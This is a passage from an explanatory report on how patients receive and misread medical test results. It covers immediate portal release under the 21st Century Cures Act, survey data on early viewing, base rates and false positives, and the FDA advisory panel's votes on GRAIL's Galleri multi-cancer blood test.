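### Results that arrive before the doctor calls

American law has since made the 1999 advice on delivering results much harder to follow. The Conversation's *The 21st Century Cures Act requires that patients receive medical results immediately* explains that Congress passed the act in 2016 to give patients full access to their electronic health information. Its rules took effect on 5 April 2021. The US health department indicated that a general policy of delaying results would probably break the rules, even if the delay only gave doctors time to read the results first. Many hospitals and clinics now post results in an online portal as soon as they are ready.

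Two analyses of the 2024 Health Information National Trends Survey, both published in 2026, show how often patients see test results before hearing from a clinician. According to Medical Economics, one led by Jemar Bather of New York University covered 4,982 adults who had been offered online access to their records and had taken a test in the past year. Of these, 68.6% had looked at a result before hearing from a clinician. *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals* (Richwine, 2026) included people without online access and found that 58% had done so. Among people who had used a portal in the past year, the figure was 76%.

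Rutgers Bloustein School's *Most patients view their test results before their doctor* reports how well Bather's early viewers thought they had understood their results:

| Own rating of understanding | Share of early viewers |
|---|---|
| Very well | 34.9% |
| Well | 31.7% |
| Fairly well | 26.8% |
| Poorly | 6.6% |

By comparison, 89% of the patients in Richwine's analysis said that their clinicians usually or always explained things clearly during a visit. Among the most digitally skilled patients, 77% understood their early results well or very well, compared with 53% of the least skilled.

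These ratings are weak evidence of how well people understand false positives. The survey covered every kind of test, and nobody checked whether respondents had understood their results as well as they said. A woman who wrongly takes a positive screening test as proof of cancer might well say that she understood it very well. The French-speaking clinicians who mistook a test's specificity for its PPV were more confident than those who got the right answer.

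Medical Xpress' *Patients found to overwhelmingly prefer immediate access to test results* (2023) describes a survey in which more than 95% of people with abnormal results still wanted their results released immediately. About 17% of them were more worried after seeing the result, compared with 5% of people with normal results. The respondents already used a portal, so people who avoid portals may feel differently. Only 28% of the patients in Richwine's analysis said anyone had offered them a choice about seeing results first. Offering the choice would help people who would rather wait for the doctor, without delaying anyone else's results.

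In *Balancing efficiency and misinterpretation*, an interview study from 2026, some general practitioners said that posting results online saved them time, while others said that it left patients uncertain and led to more calls. Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* that access alone does not ensure that patients can make sense of a result or know when to act on it.

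Routine blood tests also produce false alarms. Laboratories usually set a test's normal range to include 95% of healthy people, which gives 1 in 20 healthy people an "abnormal" result. If a panel has 20 unrelated measurements, 64% of healthy people will have at least one outside its range. The share is somewhat lower for real panels because some measurements rise and fall together. A doctor who sees such panels every day ignores most small deviations, but a patient reading the results alone on a portal may see only a warning flag.

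Patients can also ask a chatbot what a result means. A chatbot can apply Bayes' rule in seconds, but it needs the base rate, which patient portals rarely show. After a positive mammogram, the chance of cancer is 8% for a woman who went for routine screening and 48% for a woman in a group in which 10% have cancer. To give a useful answer, a chatbot would first have to ask the woman about her age, her symptoms and why she had the test.

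### Tests that people buy for themselves

People who read a hospital result online usually still have a doctor who ordered the test and will follow it up, but people who buy a test for themselves may not.

Companies sell whole-body scans to people without symptoms. If a scan checked 20 places in the body and each check had a false positive rate of 2%, a third of healthy customers would get at least one false positive. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated screening, except that all the checks happen on one day.

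Galleri, the blood test for many cancers, is already sold by prescription in the United States, typically for $700 or more in cash. GRAIL, the manufacturer, applied for FDA approval in January 2026, and an FDA advisory panel considered the application on 23 September. According to FDA's *Molecular and Clinical Genetics Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), the proposed use was screening for the "early detection" of many types of cancer in adults aged 50 or older, with a diagnostic examination after any positive result.

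Mogensen (2026), in *Blood test for multiple cancers clears crucial hurdle*, gives the votes of the ten members:

| Question | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the test safe? | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Is it effective? | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 7 | 2 | 1 |

ABC News' *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that FDA staff and outside experts debated the test's possible harms for hours. These included false alarms, but the FDA's chief reviewer stressed missed cancers, since the test failed to find about two in three of the cancers diagnosed over the following year. Victor van Berkel, a doctor on the panel, called his vote in favour "a hopeful rather than an accurate one". Colin Pritchard, a cancer researcher at the University of Washington, told Mogensen that false positives could harm people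 at low risk unnecessarily, for example through expensive scans or biopsies. He wanted more research on whom to test and how to follow up a positive result.

The panel also objected to the word "early" because GRAIL had not shown that the test was effective for early detection. The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026) reports that the panel called for such claims to be removed. The next day, GRAIL still used the word in the title of its announcement, *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026).

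The word "early" could affect how people read a positive result. One man in the English interviews remembered the nurse saying that he had "the early stages of cancer", although a signal does not show whether a person has cancer or how advanced it is. People who buy an "early detection" test may be more likely to make the same mistake.

News reports could also mislead people. The Associated Press wrote that about two thirds of people who tested positive in GRAIL's main study, an English trial of 140,000 people, turned out to have cancer, but the published figure is 52%.

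The age limit is itself a safeguard because it keeps the base rate up. If a younger buyer has a 0.1% chance of a cancer diagnosis within a year, a positive result would raise that chance to only about 10%, compared with 60% for people who tested positive in PATHFINDER 2. This calculation uses the study's likelihood ratio of 109 and assumes that the test is equally accurate at younger ages.

The FDA usually follows its panels' advice but doesn't have to. It had not announced a decision by early December 2026. Approval could lead Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and private insurers to pay for the test, and many more people would then take it.

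### Whom the safeguards protect

One way to read this history is that medicine adapted by building checks around the result, so that patients don't have to calculate anything. HIV testing is the best example. In WHO's model, a client who treats a diagnosis after three positive tests as certain will be right 99.9% of the time, even if only 1% of those tested have the virus. The client still neglects the base rate, but the mistake rarely does harm. In such a programme, a German counsellor who told clients that a positive result is always right would be nearly correct.

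Online portals provide only limited support for the opposing view that such safeguards fail once people order tests and read the results alone. Portals let patients see the result first, but the clinic still arranges the next test. A woman who misreads her mammogram result is therefore likely to have some days of needless fear and then the same follow-up she would have had without the portal. The surveys of portal users don't show how many people act on a result before they hear from a doctor.

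The objection is stronger for prenatal tests, because parents can end a pregnancy before anyone confirms the result, and an FDA warning can't prevent this. It is strongest for tests that people buy themselves. In the English Galleri trial, a nurse gave each person the PPV and made the hospital referral, while many patients at the Boston clinic had struggled to find any doctor who would follow up their result.

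The FDA could require some of that support as a condition of approval. The Associated Press lists three of the panel's proposed warnings: buyers should keep up their usual screening, should not take a negative result as a guarantee, and should know that the test's benefits still need more study. None of the three covers how often a positive result is false.
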